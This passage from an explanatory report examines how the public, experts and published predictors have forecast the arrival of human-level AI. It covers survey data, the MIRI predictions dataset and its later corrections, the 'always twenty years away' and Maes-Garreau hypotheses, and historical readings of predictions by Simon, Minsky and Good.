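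Creative Computing, a magazine for computer hobbyists, ran a similar poll in the 1970s. Its *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) found that 92% of adults agreed that a person could not escape the influence of computers, and about a quarter thought that computers took more jobs than they created. Respondents rated statements such as "Computers are a tool just like a hammer or lathe", which resembles one of Lee's two beliefs. Some of the printed statements were about the future, such as "Computers will create as many jobs as they eliminate", but they included no year.

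The longest series from this period also concerns jobs. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trend across time* reports that the US National Science Foundation ran eight surveys between 1983 and 2003 that asked whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. The answers can show whether Americans became more worried about unemployment, but not whether they expected machines to match people soon. Pollsters took up the subject in the 1980s, when unemployment was relatively high, and a recession could change the answers without changing people's views of the technology.

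Two newer polls on concern have the same limitation, because neither asked when AI would reach any level of ability. In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2017), 72% of Americans were worried about a future in which robots and computers do many human jobs, and 33% were enthusiastic. Bentley University and Gallup have asked Americans in several years whether AI does more harm than good. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, the share who said "more harm" rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, after attitudes had improved for two years. Someone might switch to "more harm" because her son's school has started to use a chatbot to mark essays, without changing her view of when machines will match people.

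Rasmussen Reports, an American polling company, came closer to asking for a forecast. It asked how likely it was that robots or computers would do most jobs in America 25 years from now. In Rasmussen Reports' *Could a Robot Do Your Job?*, 67% thought this at least somewhat likely, up from 61% a year earlier. When the company asked the question in June 2018, it surveyed 1,000 adults and gave a margin of error of 3 percentage points, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2018). If both polls in the comparison had that margin, the margin for the difference between them would be:

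√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 percentage points

The six-point rise is therefore probably real, but it doesn't have to mean that anybody changed their mind. The 25 years start from the date of the poll, so the end date moves one year later each year. A person who has always expected robots to take over in 2043 would answer "unlikely" in 2017 and "likely" in 2018.

### Surveys that asked when

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans for the probability of high-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined the term as machines that can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". The results appear in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*.

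| By the year | Lower quartile | Median | Mean | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 54% | 54% | 70% |
| 2038 | 50% | 70% | 70% | 88% |
| 2068 | 70% | 88% | 80% | 97% |

Zhang and Dafoe also fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, as AI Impacts does with researchers' answers. The average curve reached 50% in 2026. They had not asked about any year before 2028, so this date depends on the shape of the fitted curves.

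The corresponding date in AI Impacts' 2016 survey of researchers was 2061, but that survey used a stricter definition. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that the definition explains the 35-year gap. They point to a July 2017 pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, in which the median respondent gave a 44% chance by 2027 and 62% by 2037. They write that the pilot used AI Impacts' definition, but the wording they print concerns computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", a much easier standard to meet. The pilot therefore can't show that the definition made little difference.

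Better evidence for their conclusion comes from the survey of researchers that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019. It used a 90%-of-tasks definition close to the one in the public survey, yet the researchers' date was still 2060. Within the public sample, the 195 people with degrees in computer science or engineering also gave lower probabilities for the distant future. Their median for 2068 was 73%, compared with 88% for everyone else.

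The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, has asked Americans when they expect advances in AI in several waves of its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Each wave uses a new sample. The institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that 1,232 adults took part in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023 and 1,099 in a supplementary survey that summer. One question asks people to guess how many years it will be until robots or AIs are sentient, meaning able to have feelings such as pain. In 2023 the median answer was five years, or 2028, significantly sooner than people had expected in 2021. The 2023 medians were also five years for human-level AI and for superintelligence, but only two years for AI with "general intelligence".

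The polling firm Public First asked Americans in 2023 and 2024 when an AI "as smart as a human" was likely to be developed. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 56% expected it by the end of the 2030s in the first poll and 55% in the second. Over the same year, the share who said that AI was developing faster than they had expected rose by about a fifth, to 51%. The overall forecast barely changed, even though people surprised by the pace of development might be expected to bring their dates forward. Either they hadn't connected their surprise with the arrival of human-level AI, or others had moved their dates back.

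### The public and experts on the same question

When researchers have asked the public and experts the same question, the results have differed from Zhang and Dafoe's, which are often taken to show that the public expects powerful AI sooner than experts do.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked a sample of the general public its expert panel's questions about long software tasks. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers when AI would have "subjective experience", meaning that it could perceive and feel things from its own point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The table gives the median answers.

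| Question | Public | Experts or AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Year AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2037 | 2030 |
| Longest software task AI can do with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Year the chance of AI with subjective experience reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Chance of such AI by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Chance that such AI will never exist | 25% | 10% |

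The public expected slower progress on software tasks than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR's result for Mythos, 3 hours and 6 minutes, exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey had closed.

The institute also asked people to rate how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and agriculture is at level 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages cover only people who answered both times, so new members cannot have caused the rise. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

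Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between experts' and the public's median forecasts about subjective experience in AI, but the public was more inclined to think that it would never happen.

So the public doesn't always expect faster AI progress than experts do. The questions on which it gave very early dates used broad terms such as "human-level" or "almost all tasks". When a question is about eight-hour software tasks, people are less likely to imagine a system they already know. That might explain the difference, but the samples and years also differed, and nobody has tested this by asking the same members of the public and the same experts both kinds of question.

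### Guesses and round numbers

Most people have never tried to work out when machines will reach human ability, and may first think about it when a pollster asks. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 40% of respondents weren't sure whether sentient AI was possible, and another 25% thought it was not. A median number of years from such a group is based partly on guesses, and respondents are explicitly asked for an answer "if you had to guess".

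People's answers about AI in general can also be hard to reconcile with their answers about themselves. The median respondent in Zhang and Dafoe's survey gave a 70% chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person within 20 years. In 2024 Public First asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how likely it was that AI could do their own job as well as they could within 20 years, and the average was 4.7. The polls were six years apart and a rating is not a probability, but it would be odd if people had become so much less optimistic about AI progress after ChatGPT. They may find it easier to imagine a machine replacing workers in general than replacing them.

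The public's guesses tend to be round numbers. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the public's median years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI with subjective experience were 2030, 2050 and 2075. This form of the question did not allow the answer "never", so some respondents had to contradict themselves. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that it will never happen cannot consistently name a year for a 90% chance, because they think the chance never exceeds 75%.

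Zhang and Dafoe's quartiles and medians also cluster, nearly all at 30%, 50%, 70% or 88%. These are the rounded midpoints of the ranges 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and 80–95%. If people chose from those ranges and the survey recorded the midpoints, a small change of opinion could move the median by 18 or 20 points, or not at all. The well-known median of 54% doesn't fit this pattern, but it equals the mean. Every row counts all 2,000 people, although 12% to 18% said "I don't know" to other questions about HLMI. People who gave no forecast may have been assigned the mean, which would make 54% a product of the calculation rather than an answer that many people gave.

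### Definitions few people share

More than 40% of the Americans in Public First's 2024 poll believed that an AI would have to feel emotions to be as smart as a human, which AI Impacts' definition does not require. Yet 28% thought that an AI as smart as a human had already been developed. Some of them may have been thinking of a computer's speed at arithmetic, since many people in the poll believed that AI was good at maths and poor at sounding sympathetic. Dupont and colleagues point out that this is almost the opposite of how language models perform.

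The Sentience Institute's medians suggest similar confusion. The median estimate was five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence, which is normally defined as AI far beyond human ability. Many respondents probably saw little difference between the terms, though they might instead have expected one to follow the other within months.

Different polls produce different results even on simple questions about the present. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) compares two surveys from 2023 that asked whether any existing AI was sentient. Public First found that 5% of respondents thought so, while the AIMS survey found 19%. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much within a year, so most of the gap probably comes from the wording or the sample. The gap is larger than many of the trends that people try to find by comparing polls.

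### Online samples

Many surveys about AI recruit people through websites that pay them to answer questions. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) tested whether this affects the results by giving the 2024 AIMS survey to two groups. The first was 1,099 adults recruited through Ipsos and other panels to match the census on age, sex, region, race, education and income. The second was 1,510 adults recruited through the "Representative Sample" option on Prolific, a website popular with academic researchers.

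The Prolific and Ipsos groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. In the Prolific group, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% in the Ipsos group. Prolific users were less likely to believe that sentient AI already existed (11% compared with 17%) and saw less risk in AI. Pollsters usually correct such differences by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. But Pauketat and colleagues found that age, income, politics and experience with AI did not reliably explain the gap, so weighting on these factors would not have removed it.

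It is risky to treat an online survey from one year and a nationally representative survey from another as a single trend. The median estimate of the chance of human-level AI within ten years rose from 44% in Zhang and Dafoe's 2017 pilot survey to 54% in their 2018 main survey. But the pilot used Mechanical Turk, and the main survey used a different sample and a different definition, so the rise is weak evidence of how public opinion changed that year.

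### The measured years and the blanks

These polls contain no numerical forecasts of human-level AI by the public before 2017, when Zhang and Dafoe ran a pilot and Toby Walsh surveyed newspaper readers. The earlier polls include scattered measurements of how people felt about computers in the 1960s and 1970s, and a series about jobs from 1983 to 2003. They don't show whether the public expected thinking machines sooner during the expert-systems boom of the 1980s, or stopped expecting them when the boom ended.

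Even recent changes in public opinion about AI are hard to measure. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023, and concluded that the field lacked high-quality tracking studies. A large number of polls cannot show a trend unless they repeat the same question in successive years.

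The AIMS surveys provide the best evidence of a change. Between late 2021 and the spring of 2023, Americans came to expect sentient AI sooner. ChatGPT was released between the two waves, and researchers also expected HLMI much sooner in AI Impacts' 2023 survey than in its 2022 survey. But AIMS had no 2022 wave, so it is impossible to tell whether the public changed its mind before or after ChatGPT's release. A Google engineer's claim that one of the company's language models was sentient also made news in 2022, and it was more directly about sentience than ChatGPT's release was.

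Since then, the available survey series have changed little. Public First's figure was flat from 2023 to 2024, and the public's view of AI's importance hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. For earlier decades, historians have to infer the public's expectations from newspapers, which show what readers were told about the future of computers but not how much of it they believed.

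## Collections of dated predictions

People published predictions about AI even in the decades without expert polls. A researcher can gather these predictions into a table, with one row each, and analyse them much like survey answers. The best-known collection comes from the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The institute paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature, and they found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950.

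Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Other kinds of prediction about AI, such as scenarios, plans for building it and arguments that nobody can build it, don't need a date. Armstrong first presented the data in an August 2012 blog post, *AI timeline predictions*, where he called the list "necessarily incomplete".

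### Turning a sentence into a year

The 95 predictions came in different forms. Some people named a year, some gave a range, and some wrote about machines slightly below human level or far above it. Armstrong went through the list and reduced each prediction to one year. He gives his rules in *AI timeline prediction data*:

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If someone gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.
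- For a collection of expert opinions, he took the median expert's date.
- If someone gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. The list had about as many of one as of the other, and few of either.

These rules don't settle phrases such as "within thirty years" or "during this century", which can mean either a range or a final date. Armstrong read the surrounding text and decided case by case. A 1990 prediction that human-level AI would arrive within thirty years counts as 2020 if the phrase means a final date, but as 2005, the midpoint, if it means a range.

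Irving John Good's 1965 prediction shows how much such a decision can matter. He thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. If the prediction is recorded as the last year of that period, the date is 2000, or 35 years ahead. If it is recorded as the midpoint between 1965 and 2000, the date is 1982, only 17 years ahead, which would place Good among the people who thought AI was about twenty years away.

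The midpoint rule can also produce a year that the predictor never had in mind. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy, whose estimate in 1977 was "five to 500 years". The rule would turn this into 2229 and erase the uncertainty McCarthy was expressing.

Armstrong published the predictions with and without his own dates. He encouraged others to decide in advance on rules for assigning dates, then apply them to the undated version. AI Impacts later coded the predictions differently. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* records up to two years for each statement: one by which the speaker implied that human-level AI was more likely than not, and one by which they implied it was less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second year, 2080.

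This avoids a problem with midpoints. Under Armstrong's rules, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" can be assigned dates fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing. But if someone says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, AI Impacts' method records the year 3000, even if the speaker expects AI much sooner.

AI Impacts also removed duplicates, summaries of large surveys, statements that weren't about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It added a few predictions that the original search had missed, and ended up with 65.

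| Version | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's dates, original 95 predictions | 2030 | 2040 |
| Armstrong's dates, edited dataset | 2030 | 2046 |
| AI Impacts' "more likely than not" dates | 2037 | 2067 |
| AI Impacts' "less likely than not" dates | 2033 | 2067 |

The editing did not change the median, but the new coding moved it by three to seven years. The means are of little use because a few extreme dates dominate them. One is Armstrong's own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he included in the dataset as a non-expert prediction though he no longer believed it. It alone raises the original mean by almost two years.

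### Experts and non-experts

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor predictions before they looked at the data. Research on expertise suggests that experts do well when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades, and the event can happen only once.

Experts often predicted dates fifty years apart, so many of them had to be badly wrong. Armstrong and Sotala calculated the number of years between when each prediction was made and the date it gave, and counted how many of these horizons were 16 to 25 years.

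| Group | Predictions | 16 to 25 years ahead | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62 | 21 | 34% |
| Non-experts | 33 | 13 | 39% |
| All | 95 | 34 | 36% |

They concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of journalists, writers and amateurs, and so expertise added nothing. Even if the data are taken at face value, the groups are too small to support this. If they were random samples, the margin of error on the difference between their shares would be about 20 percentage points, so the comparison could easily have missed a large difference.

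The finding is also erroneous, as AI Impacts reports in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. AI Impacts offers a substitute that divides the same predictors into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. It thinks these groups look fairly different, and Armstrong contributed a new chart that could replace the ones in the original paper. The figures for experts and non-experts in the table above are therefore unreliable. The total is safer to use, because 34 of the 95 horizons fall in the band no matter who counts as an expert. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, still repeats the original claim that expert and non-expert predictions are indistinguishable.

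AI Impacts' groups are small, but they show why the mix of people matters. These are the median "more likely than not" dates for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The last figure, 2101, is especially unreliable because it is the median of six predictions, so one or two people can move it by decades. When AI Impacts compares the same kind of people with survey respondents, it uses 2062 instead.

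AGI researchers expected human-level AI 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the gap is about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups, but at least sixty between the least optimistic. Self-selection may explain the gap, or people who work on AGI may know something that others don't. AI Impacts cannot separate these explanations, so it treats the gap of roughly two decades as the most that self-selection could account for. Either way, if the share of AGI researchers in a collection rose, its predictions would shift earlier even if nobody's expectations had changed.

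### Whether AI is always twenty years away

The best-known result from the dataset is that people always seem to expect human-level AI in about twenty years. Of the predictions, 36% placed it 16 to 25 years ahead, but Armstrong and Sotala call the experts' share "weak evidence" of a preference for that range. The usual, cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will remember the prediction if it fails.

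Whether 36% is a lot depends on what share one would expect without any such preference. If horizons were spread evenly from 1 to 50 years, 20% would fall in any ten-year band. If the range were 1 to 30 years, 33% would, which is close to what Armstrong and Sotala found. The data don't show which comparison is right. People also favour round numbers, so they are more likely to say "twenty years" or "twenty-five years", which fall in this band, than "thirteen".

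Choosing the edges of a band of years after seeing where the predictions cluster also makes the cluster look more impressive. In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong began with a stereotype that AI is always 20 to 30 years away. He suspected the true period was shorter, plotted the data, and wrote that the stereotype was not exactly right "but a 15-25 one would be". A fair test would apply the new band to new predictions.

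Armstrong and Sotala found further support in 15 predictions that had already failed. Their horizons looked much like those of the whole dataset, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that recent predictions had the same flaws. But no human-level AI existed in 2012, so every prediction for an earlier year had failed. A prediction made in 1995, for example, could be among the failed ones only if its horizon was less than 17 years.

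AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* uses an invented example to explain the problem. In a simplified version, equal numbers of people in 1980, 1990 and 2000 predict that AI will arrive in 10, 20 and 30 years, and someone checks the predictions in 2012.

| Prediction made in | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990, failed | 2000, failed | 2010, failed |
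| 1990 | 2000, failed | 2010, failed | 2020, still open |
| 2000 | 2010, failed | 2020, still open | 2030, still open |

Half of the failed predictions have a horizon of 10 years and only one in six has a horizon of 30, although people made equal numbers of each. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter horizons than the dataset as a whole, even if how far ahead people predict never changes. If the horizons in the two sets really look the same, recent predictions must have had shorter horizons than old ones. That would be evidence against Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion, though 15 predictions are too few to establish it.

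Comparing predictions from different periods is a more direct test of whether the horizon has "always" been the same. AI Impacts found a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and its horizon. Horizons were also similar in predictions from before and after 2000. At any given number of years ahead, the share of people who expected AI by then differed between the two groups by at most 15 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. This fits a constant horizon, but most of the predictions were made within about twenty years of one another, so they provide little evidence about the whole period since 1950.

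The exception is a group of six predictions from before 1980, all with horizons below the dataset's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is:

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

So the earliest predictors were probably more optimistic than later ones. This calculation treats the six predictions as independent, which is doubtful in such a small field. The 1972 poll, which had about ten times as many respondents, also suggests that these six were more optimistic than their colleagues.

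A constant horizon isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Suppose human-level AI needs one breakthrough, and a researcher thinks it has a 3.4% chance of happening each year. She will say there is a 50% chance of human-level AI within twenty years. If the breakthrough hasn't happened ten years later and she has learned nothing else, she should give the same answer. AI Impacts makes the more general point that a constant horizon suggests people aren't learning much about the arrival date from events, but can be a reasonable response to having little information.

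### Predictions and the predictor's lifespan

Another theory holds that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk about it in 1993. She had collected public predictions of when people would be able to transfer their minds to computers, and compared the dates with the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the dates matched in every case. But Kevin Kelly reports in *The Maes-Garreau Point* that Maes neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data.

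Kelly tried to repeat the exercise with predictions of the Singularity, the moment when superhuman AI would make the future impossible to imagine. He found that half of the predictions fell before the predictor's own death, assuming the predictor lived to 100. This result is much weaker than Maes's claim that predictions cluster just before death, because Kelly counted any date within a very long life. He nevertheless proposed a "Maes-Garreau law", named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to this law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime.

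Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates were spread evenly across the thirty years before and after expected death, about ten would fall within that range by chance.

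AI Impacts checked the theory by comparing people's ages with their horizons. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were eighty, a thirty-year-old would say fifty years and a seventy-year-old would say ten, so the correlation between age and horizon would be close to −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives the actual correlation as −0.017, which is good evidence against the strong version of the law for human-level AI. AI Impacts thinks the law could still hold for mind uploading or the Singularity, which would save a person from death more directly.

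### Statements left out of the record

People who think AI is far away are less likely to publish a date, and collectors can overlook them even when they do. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives an example from the original dataset. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The dataset recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction of AI by 2029, but left out Kapor's because he was betting that no computer would pass by then.

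The dataset also contained several predictions of exactly 70 years. They came from people who had apparently been asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The collectors recorded "within 70 years" as a prediction of 70 years and ignored the other answers. If the question had said 40 years, the dataset would have contained predictions of 40 years instead. AI Impacts has tried to correct these errors in its own version.

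Collections of predictions miss some expectations that no search can recover. AI Impacts imagines ten authors who each write a book about life in 2050, and who expect human-level AI in ten different decades of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will describe it in their books, while the others will write about something else, so a collection will include only the early dates. Publication can also favour early dates because authors and publishers prefer surprising claims, and because people worry more about a danger ten years away than one a century away. Very late dates can be surprising too, so the preference for surprise can favour both extremes.

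AI Impacts estimated the size of the bias by comparing seven sets of survey answers with public statements by similar people. Survey respondents need much less reason to speak, since they only have to answer a question. Three surveys gave later medians than the statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years. One gave a median two years earlier, and the other three fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts concluded that this bias probably makes public statements less than a decade too early.

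That estimate is rough and may be too low. One set of interviews counted as both survey answers and public statements, so part of the comparison compares data with itself. Statements can also give a later year than the one by which the speaker thought the event 50% likely, as with the prediction for the year 3000, which makes the speakers seem less optimistic than they were. For the AI@50 conference audience, AI Impacts used a median of 2056, fifty years ahead, but most of that audience chose "more than 50 years" or "never", so the actual median was later.

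### Who made the predictions

Muehlhauser, who had helped commission the original dataset, reviewed it in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, now Coefficient Giving. He found that a few connected groups had supplied most of AI Impacts' 65 predictions. He counted 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, 23 from people the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, and 29 from others.

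These numbers add up to 75 instead of 65, most likely because 29 is a misprint for 19. The first three groups would then account for 46 of 65 predictions, or 71%, which agrees with Muehlhauser's statement that they supplied about 70%. If there were 75 predictions, their share would be only 61%.

The futurists discussed AI with one another on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, or corresponded with people who did. Eighteen predictions from such a circle are much less informative than eighteen from people who have never met. Kruel's interviewees were more varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. But Kruel asked them much the same questions, so their predictions are closer to survey answers than to volunteered predictions. They also make up about a third of the dataset and all date from 2011 and 2012, so a pattern in the whole dataset may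 reflect expectations in those two years more than expectations over six decades.

The searchers' connections probably shaped the selection as well. The Singularity Institute had created the website LessWrong, where Kruel published most of his interviews, and one of the institute's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to the circle of futurists. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers from the machine learning community would have found quite different predictions. He came across several predictions that were missing from the dataset, though he hadn't looked for them systematically. He also often found that later accounts differed from the original sources.

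The dataset does little to fill the gap between the 1972 poll and the surveys that began in 2005. It contains only three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three are estimates of when computers would match the brain's processing power. They cannot show whether the boom in expert systems made other researchers expect human-level AI sooner.

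### Predictions since 2023

No newer collection continues the Singularity Institute's dataset under its original rules. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) follows people who have made at least two forecasts. AI Impacts' rule against repeated predictions within ten years prevents people who predict often from being counted twice, but it also hides changes of mind. For example, it would keep only one of two predictions by Good. In 1962 he predicted that machines would bring about an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, so his horizon had grown from 16 to 24 years.

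The 2026 collection includes forecasts of roughly when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. In 2023 and 2024, most of its forecasters moved their dates earlier. In 2025, most of those who revised their dates moved them later, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier again. Like a panel survey, the collection follows the same people over time, but its author chose people with good track records, accepted fairly loose matches between definitions, and grouped the forecasts into four dates. It is therefore better evidence of the direction of the changes than of their size.

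The forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in early 2026. If AI were always twenty years away, the dates would have kept moving later. The most prominent predictors' horizons have also become much shorter. The leaders of AI companies expect AGI in two to five years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, and Sarma and colleagues report that some credible forecasters now expect it in one to four.

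Jessica Taylor gathers predictions every year and checks the old ones. Her list for 2025, in *2025 in AI predictions*, has 73 predictions about 2026 or later, sorted by the latest year they mention. Of these, 53 are about 2030 or earlier and only three are about 2041 to 2050, which was 16 to 25 years away. None of those three clearly belongs in that period. Two are ranges, "five to twenty" years and "5 to 25 years", with midpoints of about 12 and 15 years. In the third, the AI researcher Andrew Ng says only that AI that can do any intellectual task is "decades away or longer".

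Taylor's list exaggerates the change because she prefers specific predictions that she can check soon, many of which are about things like data centres or electricity use. She also notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Of the 12 older predictions about 2025 that she assessed, most were overestimates. The only one she marked as simply correct came from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who predicted that no system would complete more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of the year.

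Researchers' expectations for HLMI were far outside the 16-to-25-year band in 2016 and have since moved into it, with an 18-year horizon in AI Impacts' latest survey. The old pattern therefore seems to persist in one place, though these expectations haven't always fit it.

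## Historical studies of the periods of optimism and disappointment

Historians read each prediction in context in the original document and compare it with letters, grant decisions and later recollections, whereas a collection of predictions records only a name and a year for each. *An introduction to the history of AI*, which opens a journal issue on the subject, notes that historians have only recently begun to give it sustained attention. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, complains that most earlier histories of AI came from researchers in the field and had a narrowly American point of view.

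### Simon, Minsky and Good in context

Herbert Simon's claim that machines would do "any work a man can do" within twenty years is often dated to 1965. Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which moves the predicted year from 1985 to 1980. In the surrounding passage, which Muehlhauser also quotes, Simon was describing what would be technologically possible, and he added that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage. His examples included some manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, and face-to-face services.

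Economists call this comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can write ten reports in the time a person writes one, but can clear only two plots of ground in the time a person clears one. The machine is faster at both jobs, but if machines are scarce, their owner gains most by having them write reports and paying people to clear the ground.

Muehlhauser thinks the passage makes it unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI. But comparative advantage can keep people in work even when machines are better at everything, so the passage shows more about the jobs Simon expected than about the machines. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes another of Simon's statements from 1960, which predicted the "technical capability of substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years".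 This supports the usual reading of Simon's prediction. The prediction still doesn't match AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, which also requires machines to be cheaper than people at every task, because Simon expected people to remain the better choice for some jobs.

Accounts of early AI hype also often cite a November 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in "from three to eight years". Darrach added that other researchers thought this somewhat wishful and commonly estimated fifteen years.

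Minsky denied the quotation when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal, though Muehlhauser did not know whether a copy survives. There are other reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the name of its main subject, the robot Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to the historian Daniel Crevier, it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, one of the researchers Darrach visited, said they had been changing computers at the time and had never demonstrated anything for Darrach.

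Darrach's mistakes make the quotation too doubtful to use as a data point, though they don't prove that Minsky's denial was true. Minsky's own writing is better evidence. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 years, that means by 1992, while the midpoint of the range in *Life* is 1975. Using the 1967 statement instead of the magazine quotation would therefore make Minsky's predicted date 17 years later.

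Minsky's later account of his views is less trustworthy than his denial. In an interview published in 1997, he said he had agreed with John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this range is from 1981, and the range is hard to reconcile with what Minsky wrote in 1967.

Irving John Good left a series of dated statements that he wrote himself, so a historian can follow how his views changed.

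| Year | What Good predicted | Date he gave | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979, with a range of 1972 to 1989 | 20 years |
| 1962 | Machines that take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | 16 years |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | "More probable than not" by 2000 | Up to 35 years |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years | 24 years |

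A table of predictions that lists Good's 1959 estimate as "1979" leaves out its condition. He estimated twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if people built such a machine within a century at all, which he considered more likely than not. If he put the chance of that at 60%, for example, he would have given only about a 30% chance of the machine being built by 1979.

Muehlhauser writes that Good had pushed his dates back by 1970. That is true compared with 1962, but 1994 is consistent with what Good wrote in 1965. He could have changed his mind at any time between 1962 and 1970, and part of the difference may be that his later statements describe a more powerful machine.

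Even careful critics can misremember a prediction. In a column in *AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1988) warned against inflated expectations. As an example, he said that a distinguished Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that computer programming would be obsolete by 1963, because people would talk to neural networks in English. When Brooks republished the column 37 years later, he went back to the paper by the professor, Bernard Widrow. Widrow had written that people would teach his new kind of machine with "the language of men" instead of programming it, and that he planned a larger version within a year. Brooks had inferred the rest, and he admitted that he had overstated Widrow's claims.

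### Two booms and two collapses

In the familiar history of AI, researchers promise too much, governments and companies fund them, the machines disappoint, and the funding disappears. This happens once between the 1950s and the 1970s and again in the 1980s. Garvey tells a version of this history that he takes from the Japanese AI community, and *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes it as a series of springs and winters.

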